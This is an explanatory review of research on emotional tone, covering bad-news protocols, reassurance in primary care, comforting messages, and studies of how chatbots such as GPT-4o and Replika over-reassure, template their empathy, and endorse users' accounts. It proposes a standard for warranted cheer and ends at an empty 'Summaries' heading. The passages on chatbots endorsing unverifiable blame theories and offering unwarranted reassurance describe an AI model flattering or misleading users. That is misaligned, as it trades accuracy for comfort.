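Even so, the study shows how a wish to be gentle can change the content of a message as well as its tone. That matters because patients act on what they are told. Lamont and Christakis cite research in which patients who were too optimistic about their cancer often asked for treatment that most doctors would consider futile. And in a 1982 survey of 1,251 Americans that Baile and colleagues cite, 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave. The templated reply's "your breakthrough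 is closer than you think" is a much smaller case of the same error, because it offers comfort as a prediction.

### How good is the evidence for the protocols?

The advice is sensible and many clinicians agree on it, but the evidence that it helps patients is mixed. Baile and colleagues admit that SPIKES is "not completely derived from empirical data", and they left open whether patients would find it useful. Doctors felt more confident after attending their workshops, but this does not show that they delivered bad news any better.

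Later trials showed that training can change what doctors do. *Enduring impact of communication skills training* (Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues, 2003) followed 160 oncologists from 34 cancer centres and analysed videotapes of their consultations. A year later, those who had taken a course had kept their improvements and interrupted patients much less often.

Stovall (2015), in *Oncology Communication Skills Training*, cites a review of 245 publications, up to early 2009, on breaking bad news about cancer. Only 41 of them tested an intervention, and only four of those measured patient outcomes.

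In three randomised trials, researchers did ask patients, and the results conflict. Fukui and colleagues (2008) trained nurses who spoke to patients on the day of a cancer diagnosis and twice in the following month. The nurses practised scenarios using the SPIKES steps, according to the Oncology Nursing Society, and *Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology* lists the results. Fujimori and colleagues (2014) trained Japanese oncologists in a similar approach, based on Japanese cancer patients' stated preferences. The largest of the three was an American trial by Randall Curtis and colleagues (2013), reported in Medical Xpress' *Simulation-based communication training does not improve quality of end-of-life care* (2013).

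| Trial | Clinicians who took the course | What their patients reported, compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fukui and colleagues | Nurses | Less depression and less distress overall; no difference in anxiety |
| Fujimori and colleagues | 15 oncologists, over two days | Less depression and more trust; no difference in anxiety or satisfaction |
| Curtis and colleagues | 232 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners, over eight sessions | No better communication; slightly more depression |

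Several differences might explain the conflict. Fujimori's oncologists were already in practice, and their patients filled in questionnaires within a week of a particular consultation. Most of Curtis's trainees were junior hospital doctors, according to the palliative care blog GeriPal, and the patients who rated them had various serious illnesses. An editorial quoted by Medical Xpress suggests that the trainees may have improved too little for patients to notice, or may not have remembered the training when they needed it.

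The favourable Japanese result also has weaknesses. Only 30 of the 153 oncologists whom Fujimori and colleagues invited took part, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in communication. Stovall relays a criticism that the researchers recruited all eligible patients, some of whom may have been hearing good news.

None of the three trials found that training reduced anxiety. According to the Oncology Nursing Society, a 2013 review by Moore and colleagues pooled two other studies with 169 participants and found that anxiety fell more among patients of the untrained clinicians. That is too little data to conclude that training makes patients anxious, but it undercuts any claim that good delivery reliably calms people, who may stay frightened however well a doctor tells them the news.

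These trials also tested whole courses, so they cannot show which parts of the advice matter. The support for giving a warning, or for waiting for the patient to react before offering sympathy, comes from studies of conversation, patients' stated preferences and clinical experience. These are reasonable grounds for a convention about tone, but weaker than the protocol's popularity might suggest.

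### What carries over to a written reply

People often prefer to give bad news in person. Head and colleagues had 35 students play managers and choose whether to tell their staff about budget decisions in person, by telephone or by memo. The students delivered refusals face to face significantly more often than by the other methods, especially when the refusal concerned pay, although the researchers had expected them to use memos. The researchers suggest that a manager in the room can judge how much to soften the news. An AI assistant writing a reply has to decide this in advance.

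Writing may have the compensating advantage of accuracy. In *Straight Talk*, a 1999 experiment by Stephanie Watts Sussman and Lee Sproull, 117 participants gave a supposed student good or bad news about something that affected the student personally. Those who wrote by computer distorted the bad news less and, according to INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999), found the task less unpleasant. But distance does not remove the reluctance to start sharing bad news. Dibble's students were just as reluctant to share a failing score with a friend who asked by email as with one who asked in person. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people in four of the cities sent on more cards with good news than with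 bad, although they had never met the recipient.

Several of the lessons also apply in writing. An assistant can give the main fact early and in plain words, put bad news before good, leave predictions as uncertain as the evidence makes them, and base any hope on something real, such as the chance to resubmit by 1 March. The rough equivalent of the first three steps of SPIKES is to read the user's message closely, since it is the only evidence of what they know and want. A direct question is usually an invitation to answer it. If it is unclear how much the person wants to hear, as it may be when someone pastes in a scan report and asks only what one word means, the assistant can explain the word and offer to go through the rest.

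A warning probably needs to be shorter in writing than in speech, because a doctor controls when the next sentence arrives, but a reader can glance down the page. "I'm afraid it's a rejection" gives about as much warning as text allows, and three sentences of cushioning are closer to stalling. It's also hard to give information in small pieces with checks in between in a single message, although a reader, unlike a patient in a consulting room, can reread a hard sentence.

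The emotions step depends most on seeing the listener because it starts with an observation. An assistant that has only just given the news has nothing to observe, so some of the phrases that Baile and colleagues recommend would be guesses in a first reply. "I can see how upsetting this is to you" is true only if the doctor can see it. "I'm sorry to have to tell you this" is safer because it concerns only the speaker's own feeling, as does the regret in the fitting reply.

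Sometimes the user's first message already shows a reaction. If the researcher had written, "I've just been turned down and I feel sick about it," the researcher would already know the news, so the assistant would start at the fifth step, and a reply that began by explaining the ranking would be too cold. In other cases the reaction comes in the second message. If the researcher reads the explanation and writes back, "I was afraid of that. It was my last chance before my contract ends," the assistant knows what is wrong and why, and can respond to that before saying more about sample sizes.

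## When is reassurance or cheerfulness warranted?

Many people who visit a family doctor have a complaint that will clear up by itself or that nobody can fully explain. The doctor then has to reassure them, which can be done in two ways. Cognitive reassurance lowers worry through information and explanation, as when a doctor rules out a serious disease and describes how a strained back usually heals. Affective reassurance lowers worry through warmth and soothing words, without new information, as in "I don't think you should worry." Guidance for doctors commonly recommends both, but the evidence is stronger for explanation than for soothing.

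### Explanation and soothing

Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, searched for studies that recorded how practitioners talked to patients and then followed the patients up. They screened 16,059 abstracts and found 16 studies that measured both cognitive and affective reassurance. The studies differed too much to pool, so the researchers compared the direction of their results.

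Patients who received more cognitive reassurance generally did better. In eight studies, they left the consultation more satisfied, less concerned or more confident of coping. In seven, their symptoms had improved more by the follow-up, and in three they used less health care afterwards. Affective reassurance had less encouraging results. Three studies linked it to greater satisfaction, but two linked it to lower satisfaction or more worry. In three of the better-designed studies, patients who received more affective reassurance went on to have more symptoms or improve less.

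One of those three was a Dutch study of 263 people with minor illnesses. Patients whose doctors explained the problem clearly and gave a good prognosis were less anxious as they left and felt healthier two weeks later. Patients whose doctors listened attentively and acknowledged their suffering felt slightly worse. But information isn't always associated with recovery. In an American study of 155 women over 65, approval from a nurse practitioner was associated with improvement in the problem that had brought them in, and lifestyle advice was associated with less improvement.

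These findings do not show that warmth makes people ill, because the researchers observed ordinary consultations and did not decide who received which kind of reassurance. The doctors may have comforted the patients who seemed worse. Two of the three unfavourable studies adjusted for the patients' condition at the start, and the third found no link between patients' initial pain and how the practitioner talked to them. That makes this explanation less likely, though a doctor may notice things that a questionnaire misses. The favourable results have a similar weakness, because a good prognosis counts as cognitive reassurance and doctors presumably give one more often to patients who are about to recover anyway.

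Pincus and colleagues took their distinction between soothing and explanation from Coia and Morley, who give two reasons why soothing might fail. They argue that soothing works quickly but wears off once the patient is at home and the pain returns, whereas the patient can still use an explanation then. They also argue that soothing leaves the patient with too little motivation or capacity to take in an explanation. Pincus and colleagues treat the second claim as unproven, and they don't know whether an explanation can work without any warmth.

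Later research is more favorable to soothing. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, generic reassurance was associated with a greater sense of being able to cope and with slightly less pain after three months. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* reports that subsequent studies have linked relationship building, generic reassurance and explanation to patients' outcomes. So there is good reason to always include the explanation, but much less reason to leave out the warmth.

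### Comforting someone who is upset

Communication researchers have studied comfort separately, mostly in everyday troubles such as break-ups and bad days at work. Their main idea is Brant Burleson's concept of person-centredness, which is how far a message recognises the other person's feelings and point of view and adapts to them. *Do We Need to Put God into Emotional Support?* (Samter, Morse and Whaley, 2012) describes three broad levels. Suppose a friend's partner has just left her.

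- A low person-centred message denies or criticises her feelings, or tells her how she ought to feel: "Cheer up, he wasn't worth it. You'll have forgotten him in a month."
- A moderate one accepts her feelings without exploring them, through sympathy, distraction or an explanation of what happened: "I'm so sorry. Let's go and see a film."
- A high one names the feelings, treats them as legitimate and helps her make sense of them: "You'd been planning that move together for a year, so no wonder you feel lost. What's the worst part?"

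The low example is cheerful, and so is one from Samter and colleagues: "Don't get so upset. When God closes one window, He opens another." People who make minimising remarks like these are usually trying to help.

High and Dillard (2012) combined 23 studies and found that more person-centred messages had better results. The relationship was stronger for perceived effectiveness (how helpful people judge a message to be) than for actual effectiveness, such as whether they feel or cope better afterwards. It was also weaker in studies where someone working with the researchers delivered the messages. Most of the evidence comes from people rating messages for imaginary situations, and people discussed their own problems in only two of the 23 studies.

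Rains, Pavlich and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Scope and Theoretical Mechanisms of Person-Centered Social Support*, had participants describe a real problem to a computer program called ListenerBot. Whatever participants wrote, the program gave one group scripted replies that acknowledged their feelings and the other group scripted replies that denied and criticised them. Distress fell further in the group whose feelings were acknowledged. The researchers' statistical models suggested that these replies made participants feel that their emotions were valid, which helped them see the situation differently and so feel less distressed.

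This is good evidence against dismissing people's feelings, and it shows that a template can comfort someone who is upset and has just said why. But the experiment compared acknowledgement with criticism, so it can't show that acknowledgement does more good than a plain, civil answer. In a similar study, *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time*, distress fell during both kinds of conversation, which suggests that some of the relief comes from writing about the problem or from time passing.

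Person-centred comfort only partly overlaps with what Pincus and colleagues found unhelpful. Their affective category groups empathy with stock phrases such as "I don't think you should worry", which Burleson's scheme would rank low because it tells people how to feel. Highly person-centred messages also include some explanation, though of the person's feelings rather than the illness. The outcomes also differ, since someone can feel better ten minutes after a kind remark and still have a bad back a month later.

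### Repeated requests for reassurance

Some people repeatedly ask for reassurance about the same worry. Someone with severe health anxiety might ask whether a headache could be a brain tumour, feel better on hearing that it is very unlikely, then remember a detail they left out and ask again. Therapists who treat health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder generally see this reassurance-seeking as part of the problem, because the relief from each answer encourages the person to ask again and they get no practice at living with a small uncertainty.

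Research in general practice is consistent with this account but doesn't test it directly. *'No need to worry'*, a study of how family doctors reassure patients, cites earlier research in which reassuring statements, such as telling patients that a test was normal, had no effect on anxiety, reduced it only temporarily or increased it. Very anxious patients tend to overestimate the chance of a medical cause, and simple reassurance doesn't persuade them otherwise. The recommended approach is to find out exactly what worries them and acknowledge it. Pincus and colleagues excluded studies of patients with hypochondriasis, so their favourable findings about explanation may not apply to the people who seek reassurance most.

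An AI assistant is available at any hour and will answer the same question 20 times in a night. Saying "it's very unlikely to be a tumour" a 20th time probably won't help, even though it's still true and the worry is just as real. The assistant could instead say that nothing in the new message changes the answer, and that the user might want to talk to a doctor about the worry itself.

### A four-part standard

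This evidence, together with the research on conversation and bad news, suggests a working standard for a single reply. It is an original synthesis, not an established test, and nobody has yet checked it against the opinions of competent judges. An expression of cheer, sympathy or reassurance is warranted if it meets all four conditions:

1. The facts support what the tone implies.
2. The person has shown the feeling that it addresses, or would very probably have it.
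3. Its strength fits what is at stake.
4. It doesn't displace the information that the person needs.

The facts matter because tone can imply something about them. "Don't worry" implies there is little to worry about, and a string of exclamation marks implies that something good has happened. In the Dutch study, the patients who did well had heard that they would probably recover, which is usually true of a minor illness.

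The condition about feelings exists because comfort can imply that someone is struggling. *The Impact of Emotional Distress on the Perceived Effectiveness* (Janson, 2012) describes an experiment by Niall Bolger and David Amarel in which participants prepared to give a speech. A person secretly working with the researchers posed as another participant, told some of them that they could use some help, and then gave advice. This left their distress unchanged or made it worse. Others heard the same advice in a question this person asked on their own behalf, and they reported the least distress. In a related diary study, people preparing for the New York bar exam reported worse moods when they noticed their partner's emotional support. Their partners may have been more openly supportive on bad days, so the experiment is the better evidence.

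The condition about stakes has the weakest experimental support. Janson expected elaborate comfort to seem excessive to people who were only slightly upset, but found that how upset people were made no significant difference to which messages they preferred. Pham (2017), in *Delivering Social Support via Online Health Messages*, asked 243 participants to imagine either that they had gained three pounds or that rapid weight gain had led to a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. They then read one of three versions of a health newsletter. The more person-centred versions made people feel better, and the benefit did not depend on which problem they had imagined. This may be because people don't mind warmth in a newsletter. The condition rests mainly on the common idea that an emotion should be in proportion to what it is about, and on complaints from people who were told to take a breath when they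 had only asked a question.

Pincus and colleagues advise practitioners who are short of time to put explanation, prognosis and treatment plans first. A written reply has no time limit, but readers skim, and three sentences of comfort at the top can make them miss the answer.

### Four cases

The table gives a failing phrase and a passing one for each of four requests.

| Request | Unwarranted | What is wrong with it | Warranted |
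|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher asks what a grant rejection letter means | "This is not a reflection of your worth." | The researcher has shown no self-doubt | "I'm sorry it isn't better news." |
| A patient asks what "benign naevus" means in a biopsy report | "Amazing news, you're perfectly healthy!" | The biopsy tested one mole | "Good news: it's an ordinary mole, not cancer." |
| A programmer pastes in a failed software test | "Don't worry, this happens to everyone!" | The programmer isn't worried, and little is at stake | "The test expects a list, but the function returns nothing when the file is empty." |
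| Someone whose mother died on Tuesday wants help writing to their manager | "At least she's at peace now." | It assumes beliefs and a consolation that the person may not share | "I'm so sorry about your mother. Here's a message you could send." |

In the grant application case, a reply can safely express brief regret, because nearly anyone would be disappointed to lose funding for their own project. Far fewer people would doubt their own worth, so reassurance about that is more likely to be misplaced.

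Cheerfulness is warranted in the biopsy case even though the message shows no emotion, because the result is good and most people who have had a mole removed and tested have spent some days worrying about cancer. But saying "good news" may not be enough. In *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, patients who feared a serious disease said it reassured them when the doctor explained why the complaint was not serious and what harmless thing was causing it. The assistant should therefore explain that a naevus is a mole and that "benign" means it is not cancer.

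Cheerfulness about a normal test result is less warranted when the symptom is still there. A patient whose heart tracing is normal still doesn't know what is causing the palpitations. Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance after diagnostic testing with a low pretest probability of serious disease*, reviewed randomised trials that compared testing with no testing in patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill. TheNNT's summary, *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*, reports that the tests did very little to relieve worry and that talking with the doctor may do more. "Your tracing is normal, so you can relax" is therefore likely to disappoint a patient who still has palpitations. It would be better for an assistant to say what the test makes unlikely, what else commonly causes palpitations, and which symptoms would be a reason to go back.

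Programmers run software tests to find mistakes, so failed tests are routine and the response usually needs no emotion. If the programmer writes, "I've been stuck on this for five hours and we release tonight," a brief "That's a miserable way to spend an evening" is fine if the fix comes straight after it. "Luckily it's a one-line change" is also fine if it's true, because it is cheerful and tells the programmer something useful.

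The bereaved person has the strongest claim to sympathy, and "so sorry" is not too much. But the assistant doesn't know whether the death was sudden, or whether mother and child were on speaking terms, so "you must be heartbroken" would be a guess. Lengthy sympathy also carries a risk. *Perceived effectiveness of grief comforting messages moderated by closeness*, a dissertation on condolences, points out that just raising a sensitive subject can remind people of something they are trying not to think about. This person asked for help with a message to a manager, and a good draft they can send without editing will probably help them more than a second paragraph of condolence.

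### Objections

Mirroring a user's feelings can be as wrong as cheerfulness. If a user writes in a panic that their career is over because they sent an email to the wrong client, "Oh no, that's a disaster" matches the feeling and makes things worse. Under the conditions, the reply has to address the panic but doesn't have to match it. The facts also have to support whatever the reply implies, so it shouldn't call the email a disaster unless it really was one.

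*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, distinguishes between soothing a person, reframing their situation, and endorsing their account of who or what is to blame. Endorsement varied almost independently of the other two, so an assistant can comfort someone without agreeing with them. "It's horrible to be passed over after months of work" soothes, while "your boss is obviously trying to get rid of you" endorses a theory that the assistant can't check. Ordinary people who rated the replies had particular trouble spotting endorsement, so they may well mistake it for kindness.

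Sympathy without any reframing may also help less than it seems to. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, participants who wrote about an upsetting event found purely emotional support just as pleasant and appropriate as support that offered a new way of seeing the event, but only the latter reduced their distress.

Cultures and individuals also differ in what they want. Samter and colleagues cite earlier work in which Asian Americans and African Americans rated highly person-centred messages as less sensitive and effective than white Americans did, with the widest gap between Black and white women. They suspected that the messages were too narrow, because few mentioned God, prayer or faith except to brush feelings aside. Another study they describe supports part of this idea. Its participants, most of them white, preferred religious messages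 for someone who had lost a grandparent, especially messages in which God helped the person cope.

Women rate highly person-centred messages slightly more favourably than men do, but in *Effects of helper and recipient sex* (2003) both sexes found such messages the most comforting. *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations* reports that patients' responses to reassurance may vary with their age, how uncomfortable their symptoms are and when the reassurance comes.

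No single range of tones will therefore suit everyone. The conditions allow for some of this variation because they refer to a particular person's feelings, and a message often contains clues about those feelings. If the bereaved user mentions that their church is arranging the funeral, a reply could mention the comfort of having the congregation around them, which would otherwise be presumptuous. Without such clues, a short, fairly plain expression is the safest choice because it falls within more people's ranges than an elaborate one. This is partly a guess, since much of the research on comfort used American students.

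A more serious objection is that hope helps people even when it goes beyond the evidence. The Dutch study gives this some support, since its title says that raising positive expectations helps patients with minor ailments, and expecting to recover may itself help them recover. In the study of older women, however, mental health improved more when the nurse practitioner offered less reassurance and optimism. A patient with a cold can also safely expect to recover, whereas a researcher who believes that a breakthrough is close may turn down another job and regret it. An assistant can be warm about the chance to resubmit without making up a forecast.

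The hardest problem for the standard is that an assistant often can't know what someone feels. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) describes good support as a chain in which the helper judges how distressed the person is, chooses a kind of support and then tailors it, so misjudging the distress undermines both later steps.

Even when a message reveals little, the assistant can use its general knowledge of how people react, as in the case of the biopsy. It can also comment on the event instead of the person. For example, "That's a disappointing result" is true of a rejected application whether or not the researcher is upset. A fair chance that the person is disappointed justifies one sentence of regret, which takes an untroubled reader a second to read, but a paragraph of comfort should wait until the person has shown distress. A few people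 who hide their distress will get a plainer answer than they needed, but they can say so in their next message, and the assistant can then respond to what they have told it.

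## How often do assistants get the tone wrong?

Measuring how often assistants get the tone wrong requires a representative sample of users' requests and judges who can say what tone each request warrants. Most studies do only part of this, counting certain kinds of phrases or comparing a model's replies with people's, usually when the user is upset. As a result, there is better evidence that assistants repeat themselves than that they misjudge the situation.

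### A template for empathy

One participant who discussed personal questions with GPT-4o noticed that nearly every reply ended the same way. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of repetition by comparing 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. All the replies answered Reddit posts from users who wanted support.

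The researchers first listed ten tactics that an annotator can identify in a text. The examples in the table are replies to someone whose manager humiliated them in a meeting. The letters come from the researchers' template.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Expresses a feeling of their own | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
| Validation (V) | Treats the person's feelings as normal or justified | "Anyone would be upset." |
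| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "It sounds as if she criticised you in front of everyone." |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises or encourages the person | "You'll get through this." |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "Her temper is outside your control." |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Write down what she said." |
| Information (I) | Gives facts or resources | "Most large companies have a complaints procedure." |
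| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience | "My old boss did that to me too." |
| Assistance | Offers personal help | "Ring me tonight if you want to talk." |
| Questioning | Asks for more detail | "What did she say?" |

In the first study, three models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field answered 101 posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Three annotators labeled the tactics in a trial sample of replies and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78), and one of them then labeled the rest. The second study used 1,000 posts and newer versions of the three models. Its human replies were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the tactics.

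In the first study, models and people both used about five different tactics per reply, but the models nearly always used the same ones. Each model paraphrased the post in at least 97% of its replies, validated the person's feelings in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. People paraphrased and advised about as often, but 17% of the psychology graduates also described an experience of their own, as did 68% of the Reddit commenters in the second study. No model did this, though it would have been odd if one had. The models also asked very few questions.

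The order of the tactics was predictable too. Because the annotators marked them in sequence, each reply becomes a string of letters. One that expresses regret, restates the problem, calls the reaction normal and gives advice becomes XPVA. The researchers then searched for a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern in text, that would fit as many of these strings as possible. The longest version is:

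`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them, a question mark means the item before it appears at most once, and a plus sign means the item before it appears one or more times.

A matching reply may open with the writer's own feeling ("I'm so sorry"). It then restates the person's situation or tells them that their feelings make sense, often both, and may add another expression of feeling or some encouragement. After that, it alternates between passages that give advice and information tied to what the person wrote and passages that offer more validation, sympathy, encouragement or a new way of seeing things. A shorter reply also matches if it stops after one of these passages and contains nothing else.

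| Writer | Replies that match | Average share of a matching reply that the template covers |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| Psychology graduates | 40% | 82% |
| **Second study** | | |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |

The researchers built the template from the first study's replies, so the second study is the fairer test. The template still fits most of the models' replies in that study and very few of the human ones.

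The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because each model is in effect one writer, while the Reddit comments presumably came from hundreds of people, whose writing would vary more anyway. The fact that models from three different companies share one template is more telling. The template also has no place for a personal story, so a comment that begins "This happened to me" can't match it, even if the rest is conventional.

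Some of the sameness may also come from the request for empathy. In the first study, the prompt told the models to act as peer supporters and write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. The psychology graduates, who were told to write their best empathic response as if to a close friend, matched the template six times as often as the Reddit commenters, who were not told to be empathic. The rates in the second study are uncertain too, because Claude's labels agreed only moderately with the human annotators' (the average F-score was 0.70, and 0.59 for validation).

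#### Does a match mean a mismatch?

A reply can follow the template and still suit the situation. The templated reply to the researcher whose grant application was rejected fits the whole formula, with regret (X), a guess at the researcher's feelings (P), a remark about their worth (E), the facts of the letter (I) and encouragement (R, V and E). The fitting reply also matches if an annotator counts its summary of the letter as a paraphrase (P). The other moves in that reply are a suggestion about the sample (A), the deadline (I) and a brief regret (X). The formula covers which moves a reply makes and in what order, but not how strong they are or whether the situation called for them.

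Every post in both studies came from someone who wanted support, so sympathy near the start was probably right for most of them. The results don't show whether the models would open the same way for someone who wanted to reset a router. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that a model that responds the same way to every kind of trouble must be ignoring some features of the situation. That is true, but they also point out that the replies refer to what the person wrote, unlike an automated voicemail message. They suggest "clichéd" as an informal description of the replies.

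One of their examples does suggest a drawback. A post described fits of rage over a video game that had led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo expressed regret, restated the problem, and said it was understandable to feel passionate about something enjoyable. It then listed six suggestions, starting with time limits on gaming and ending with professional help. Each tactic suits a person in distress, but a counsellor would probably have addressed the self-harm before suggesting time limits.

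### Positivity in mild and severe cases

Almajed and ALdayel come closer to measuring a mismatch, because their annotators judged whether the positivity in a reply suited the post. They classed 366 posts from Reddit forums for general and relationship advice as mild, and 379 from forums about stress and grief as severe. Two annotators labelled the highest-ranked human reply to each post and a reply from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The labels were the three kinds of incongruent positivity: dismissive (implying the person is overreacting), minimising (playing the problem down with generic or oversimplified advice) and unrealistic.

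| Label | Mild: people | Mild: model | Severe: people | Severe: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 15.4% |
| Minimising | 56.8% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Unrealistic | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| None of these | 11.2% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 51.0% |

The model did somewhat worse than people in severe cases, where 49% of its replies had one of the faults, compared with 36% of theirs. It did far better in mild cases, where 24% of its replies had one, compared with 89% of theirs.

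These figures come from the paper's chart. In the written discussion, several of them are assigned to the wrong groups, and the stated conclusion is that the model showed more misplaced positivity in both settings. For example, the discussion lists 76.1% of human replies to severe posts as having no fault, which can't be right if 26.8% of the same replies were minimising. The significance tests in the appendix match the chart, not the discussion.

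The human rate for mild cases is surprisingly high, perhaps because of how minimising is defined. An annotator could reasonably call a curt comment such as "just talk to him" minimising because the advice is oversimplified, even though it isn't cheerful. The label therefore probably covers bluntness as well as misplaced positivity, and people on advice forums are often blunt.

The annotators also chose which of the two replies to each post gave more emotional relief, without knowing which came from the model. In mild cases, they preferred the model's reply 66% of the time and the human one only 2% of the time. In severe cases, they preferred the human reply 50% of the time and the model's 34% of the time. For the rest, they thought the replies equally good or found no relief in either.

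The finding about severe cases matters most for emotional register mismatch, but it has two weaknesses. First, it comes from Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is small enough to run on a phone. Its results are weak evidence about the much larger assistants that most people use. Second, the two trained annotators often disagreed about severe cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for the model's replies and 0.90 for the human ones in mild cases, but fell to 0.28 and 0.34 in severe ones. The difference between people and the model may still be real, because random errors would usually make such a difference look smaller.

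Even this small model replied differently to mild and severe posts. It said the trouble would pass in about half of its replies to mild posts, but in only about 1% of its replies to severe ones, where saying so would often be hurtful. People also adjusted their replies, mentioning a similar experience in about a tenth of those to mild posts and nearly a third of those to severe ones.

Almajed and ALdayel also trained two somewhat larger models on supportive replies, some with strong emotional reactions and some with weak ones. The models trained on strong reactions seemed to produce more minimising replies, up to 62% in one condition. But an automatic classifier labelled the replies, and when the researchers tested it, it wrongly labelled 89% of the non-minimising replies as minimising. The classifier is too inaccurate to show which kind of training is better.

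### Therapists and doctors

Professionals are a better standard than Reddit comments, since part of their job is to choose a suitable tone. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues had 17 licensed therapists type replies to two scripted users. One was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents, and the other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. In May 2024, the researchers gave the same messages to seven chatbots, including GPT-4 and the companion app Replika.

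The table shows how often the average therapist and the average chatbot did each thing. The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as many words, so the last two columns give the counts divided by average length. This rough adjustment is not in the paper.

| What they did | Therapists | Chatbots | Therapists, per 1,000 words | Chatbots, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
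| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Affirmed something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The clearest difference in tone was in reassurance, which the therapists hardly used. The chatbots used it eight times as often, or about twice as often relative to the length of their replies. The chatbots also affirmed more, but only because they wrote more. The difference in sympathy was not statistically significant, and the therapists expressed more sympathy per word. The raw counts still matter because users read the whole reply.

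The therapists then read and commented on conversations with three of the chatbots. They generally liked the validation, and one said that ChatGPT's opening sounded very much like what a therapist would say. Several of their objections were about register. Most disliked that the chatbot Pi used emojis with someone in a difficult situation, and one found the emojis too casual and light-hearted. Another found generic advice to do something relaxing dismissive.

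The therapists were more worried by the chatbots' replies to suicidal thoughts. The chatbots gave firm instructions about ordinary problems but became tentative when the user was in danger. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and Replika told the user there were many reasons to stick around. The therapists said they would become much more direct at that point, and one suggested saying "you need to go to the ER". Counting only excess warmth would miss replies like these, which were gentle when the situation called for urgency.

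These results come from two conversations and from chatbots that are now old. The users' messages were scripted and never answered questions, so the study could not show whether therapists would have offered more reassurance once they knew more. A therapist's rate of reassurance also isn't necessarily right for an assistant. Many of the therapists held back reassurance because they wanted clients to reach their own conclusions, but someone who asks an assistant whether a mole is dangerous may want to hear that it isn't.

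Burns, Bice and colleagues, in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026), studied more ordinary requests. In May 2025, they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telehealth website, ten from each of ten specialties. They used the default settings and added no instructions about tone, so the replies are closer to what a user would have seen than replies from a model told to be empathic.

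Two of the researchers labelled every sentence as neutral or as expressing anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope or sadness, and ranked the three most common labels in each reply. Neutral was the most common label in all 100 of the doctors' replies and in 99 from each chatbot. In the two exceptions, fear came first because the chatbot was urging the patient to get immediate medical help.

| Second most common label | Doctors | ChatGPT | Gemini |
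|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Fear | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Hope | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Anything else, or a wholly neutral reply | 16 | 4 | 6 |

The chatbots' replies were mostly factual and, in general, not too cheerful. Hope ranked second less often in ChatGPT's replies than in the doctors'. Gemini's replies contained more fear, but the study counted ordinary warnings such as "COVID-19 can be lethal" as fear. Burns and colleagues did not judge whether the warnings were justified.

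Compassion was among the top three labels in all 100 of ChatGPT's replies (second in 80 and third in 20), compared with 82 of Gemini's and 74 of the doctors'. Some of the 100 patients were frightened or in pain, and others presumably wanted only a fact, so a chatbot that expresses compassion to all of them is likely to use the wrong tone with a few. But the label also covered practical offers, such as help finding a clinic, so some of what was labeled compassion would not seem emotional to anyone.

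The wording differed more than the counts. A doctor typically wrote "I understand your concern" or "I hope this helps", while a chatbot was more likely to write "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated". Burns and colleagues describe the chatbots' replies as relatively formulaic, opening with an emotional statement, usually of compassion or fear, and ending with another emotional appeal. They did not count how many replies followed this pattern. It resembles the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found, though here nobody had asked for empathy.

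Length complicates this comparison too. The doctors' replies averaged 194 words, ChatGPT's 477 and Gemini's 889, and a longer reply has more room for a second or third emotion. Many of the doctors' first replies were mostly follow-up questions. Some doctors may have been warmer after the patient answered, but the researchers used only the first exchange.

### Summaries

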